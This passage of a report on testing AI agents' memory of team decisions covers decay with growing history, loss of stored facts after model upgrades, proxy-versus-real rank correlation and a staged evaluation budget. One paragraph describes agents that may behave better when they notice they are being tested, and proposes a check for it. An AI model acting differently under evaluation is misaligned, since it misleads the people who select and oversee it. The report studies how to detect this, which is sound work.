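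All of this concerns METR's self-contained tasks, and Ord's model measures time in human working hours rather than calendar weeks. The model is useful for thinking about extrapolation, but it doesn't estimate how quickly an agent loses track of a team's decisions.

### Why the rate may rise or fall

Zhu and colleagues measured how an agent's memory changes as it works through more sessions. They generated histories of 50 sessions on subjects such as project decisions and code planning, and tested ten memory systems at ten points from session 8 to session 50. A program checked every answer against an answer key. The table shows results for four of the systems with an older and a newer OpenAI model.

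| Memory system | Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything and searches it | Fall in accuracy on facts still in the store | 37 points | 37 points |
| Summarises the history | Facts missing by session 50 | 88% | 56% |
| Rewrites its notes to a fixed budget | Facts missing by session 50 | 88% | 97% |
| Lets the agent manage its own notes | Facts missing by session 50 | 76% | 9% |

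The agent's answers got worse as its history grew, even when nothing was deleted and no fact changed. Similar entries accumulated, and the search returned the wrong ones more often. A better model didn't help because the search never gave it the right entry. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent rarely said it didn't know, and it increasingly gave a value that belonged to somebody else. In the clinic project, the equivalent mistake would be applying one clinic's rule about phone calls to another.

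Repeated summaries lost facts outright. But an agent that managed its own notes lost few facts if the model was good enough, and only 1% with Claude Haiku 5.5.

In longer tests, the system that searched the full history coped with changes to a fact until there were more old versions than one search could return. Its accuracy then fell suddenly. A four-week test might end too early to show this drop.

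Changing the model can also cause a sudden loss of stored facts. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 and compared the result with a run that kept the old one. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had been rewriting the memory to fit a fixed budget, the change increased the loss by 64 percentage points. Memory systems that kept the original text were hardly affected. If a team upgrades its agent's model in week 10, the agent could lose decisions it had remembered for two months.

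The rate can also fall as people repair the memory system and improve its notes. In Helwig's eight-month project, almost all the recorded crashes of the memory programs came in the first three weeks. A text-encoding fault caused twenty of them on the first day, and one fix ended those. The crashes weren't lost decisions, so this only suggests that losses might fall in the same way. Helwig and the agent also reviewed the entries the system proposed for its own records. They kept only 59 of 154 decisions and 47 of 186 dead ends, which left fewer irrelevant entries to crowd out the useful ones.

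The 50 sessions in Zhu and colleagues' main test contain about 122,000 tokens, roughly what the clinic team produces in ten days. Their agents' memory got worse as text accumulated, even though no real time passed. The test's direct questions probably also made the agents look better than they would at work. When the researchers turned the same questions into tasks, such as writing an email to "my gym", accuracy fell for every memory system they tested this way.

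### Problems that all proxies share

A flaw that raises every agent's score equally leaves their order intact. The harmful flaws are those that favour some agents over others.

If the test uses a public repository, a model released last month may have been trained on more of the project than one released last year, so it could score higher without having a better memory. This is another reason to use a private or invented project.

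A test that compresses twelve weeks into an afternoon leaves out what happens between sessions in a real project, such as model upgrades, changes to outside software, and colleagues forgetting what they agreed. Testers can add some of these events, for instance by replacing the model halfway through, but only the ones they think of.

Nothing is at stake in a simulation, so nobody steps in to prevent harm. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over six months at OpenAI, when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. This help probably favours agents that report their progress clearly, because colleagues can see when to step in.

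Real work is also less tidy than test tasks. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from companies' own requirements, describes production tasks as full of unstated constraints, open to experts' judgement, and subject to change. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program marked it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a score on single-repository issues is weak evidence about long-running feature development.

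Finally, an agent may notice that it is being tested and search its notes more carefully than it would in ordinary work. To check for this, the tester can reword ten of the proxy's requests and have the product manager put them in a real team's queue. If the agent searches its notes before acting on nine of the ten requests in the proxy but only four in the real queue, its proxy score is probably too high.

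### Comparing ranks with agents already at work

Many agents already work in real teams that have records of their work. A team can use these records, instead of running full trials, to check whether a proxy ranks agents sensibly.

Suppose a company finds eight agents that have each spent at least three months with a team. An observer reads each team's record, lists the requests that touched an earlier decision, and counts how often the agent's first submission went against it. Somebody else runs the proxy tests on the same eight agents without knowing these results. At 60 hours of reading per team and the wages assumed earlier, the observer costs about $45,000. The company then calculates Spearman's rank correlation:

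*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks, and *n* is the number of agents. Suppose the agents that the proxy ranks 1 to 8 rank 2nd, 1st, 4th, 3rd, 7th, 5th, 8th and 6th at work. The squared differences then add up to 14, and *ρ* is 0.83.

With eight agents, *ρ* has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. That is a high bar, and clearing it proves less than it seems to. A result of exactly 0.74 is compatible with a true correlation of anything from about 0.05 to 0.95. A good proxy can also miss the bar, because random variation in either set of scores lowers the correlation:

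expected correlation ≈ true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of the variation in the two sets of scores that reflect real differences between agents. If these are 0.8 for the proxy and 0.5 for the records, even a perfect proxy would reach only about 0.63. A company should therefore collect more requests per agent before it rejects a proxy. With 20 agents, the threshold falls to about 0.45.

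The company should also include some agents that it expects to do badly. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares 29 pairs of leading entries on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the results don't show which entry is better in any pair. If the eight agents are that similar, their order is mostly chance.

Differences between teams are harder to deal with. An agent may rank first only because its team writes clear summaries. When Hua pooled pull requests from many developers, those written with Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 percentage points higher than those written with the stronger Fable 5. Among pull requests from the same developer in the same repository, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examines the variation between repositories, using pull requests by people in the same repositories for comparison.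 The safest remedy is to put two agents on each team and assign tickets to them at random. If that isn't possible, the observer can at least compare each agent with the people on its own team.

### Joining a project after three months

A tester can get most of a real project's difficulty without waiting for the project's history to build up. The agent joins the team in week 13 of a sixteen-week project, receives the full project record, and works for the last month. In the clinic project, the agent would start with about a million tokens of chat and meeting records, and a week later the product manager would ask for the free-appointment search.

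Before the agent arrives, an observer lists the decisions made in the first twelve weeks and marks which still hold. The agent then reads the record one day at a time, taking notes as it goes, as in the recorded-project tests. The replay takes hours, and afterward the agent works with real colleagues on real requests, with real consequences.

Several agents can share one project, with one working with the team while the others handle the same requests on copies of the code. Only the first submission on each request counts, because colleagues don't reply to the agents working on copies. If the team is hiring, a human newcomer with the same record would make a useful comparison.

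Adding the agent after twelve weeks limits what can be tested, because the agent made no promises and took part in no discussions during that time. The team has also developed its habits without an agent, so it may have written down less than it would have for one. Decisions made in unrecorded conversations are missing from the record, whereas an agent present at the time might have noticed their effects and asked about them. Late entry is still a common situation, because many companies will first use an agent on a project that is already under way.

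### Spending a fixed budget in stages

Suppose an organisation has $1.5 million and wants to choose among twelve agents. A full project costs $300,000 in wages, so the budget would cover only five, which isn't enough to give each agent one. It makes more sense to remove the weak agents cheaply and spend the larger sums on the few that remain. The costs below are rough estimates that assume the same wages as before and leave out the cost of running the agents in the last two stages.

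| Stage | Purpose | Rough cost | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a recorded project, 12 agents | Remove agents that can't recall decisions even when asked | $30,000 | Drop agents that do no better than keyword search; keep at most eight |
| Chained programming tasks, 8 agents | Remove agents whose code is too weak for memory to matter | $40,000 | Drop agents that pass under 60% of tasks when given the evidence; keep at most five |
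| Simulated workplace, 5 agents | Test promises, reversed decisions and asking the right person | $130,000 | End the programme if no agent gains clearly from its memory; otherwise keep three |
| Late entry into three real projects, 3 agents | Check the proxies' ranking against real work | $270,000 | Remove an agent after two serious violations; pause if the ranking is reversed |
| Full trials of one agent in three projects | Find failures that no shorter test produced | $990,000 | Stop a trial if users or their data are at risk |

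The rank comparison adds $45,000, bringing the total to about $1.5 million. Together, the three proxies and the rank comparison cost $245,000, less than the wages for one full project. In the last two stages, a company that would have built the software anyway pays extra only for observers, so its total is around $380,000.

The organisation should run the rank comparison as soon as the proxies are ready, before relying on them to reject any agent. If the correlation is close to zero or negative, the organisation should improve the proxies before using them this way.

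The organisation shouldn't send only the best three agents on to real projects, because it would then never find out whether it had rejected a good one. It could send the top two and one that did poorly in the simulated workplace, provided that a person reviews everything the weak agent submits. If the weak agent then does best, something is wrong with the proxies, and the full trials should wait until the organisation knows what. If the three agents finish in the predicted order, that is encouraging but not strong evidence, because there is a one in six chance of getting that order by luck.

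Three full trials are too few to compare two agents or to establish a failure rate. Even if none of the three has a serious violation, the true rate could be as high as 63% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit). The trials are meant to find unexpected problems, such as a habit that annoys colleagues by month three or a decision that is lost when the model changes. Each problem can become a new probe in the simulated workplace, where testing the next agent for it costs far less.

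The agent that wins the full trials will probably have a successor by the time they end. The organisation can still run the short tests on the new version before upgrading. For comparison, METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks. The runs themselves should take about a day, and the rest of the time goes on set-up, restarts and checks for cheating.
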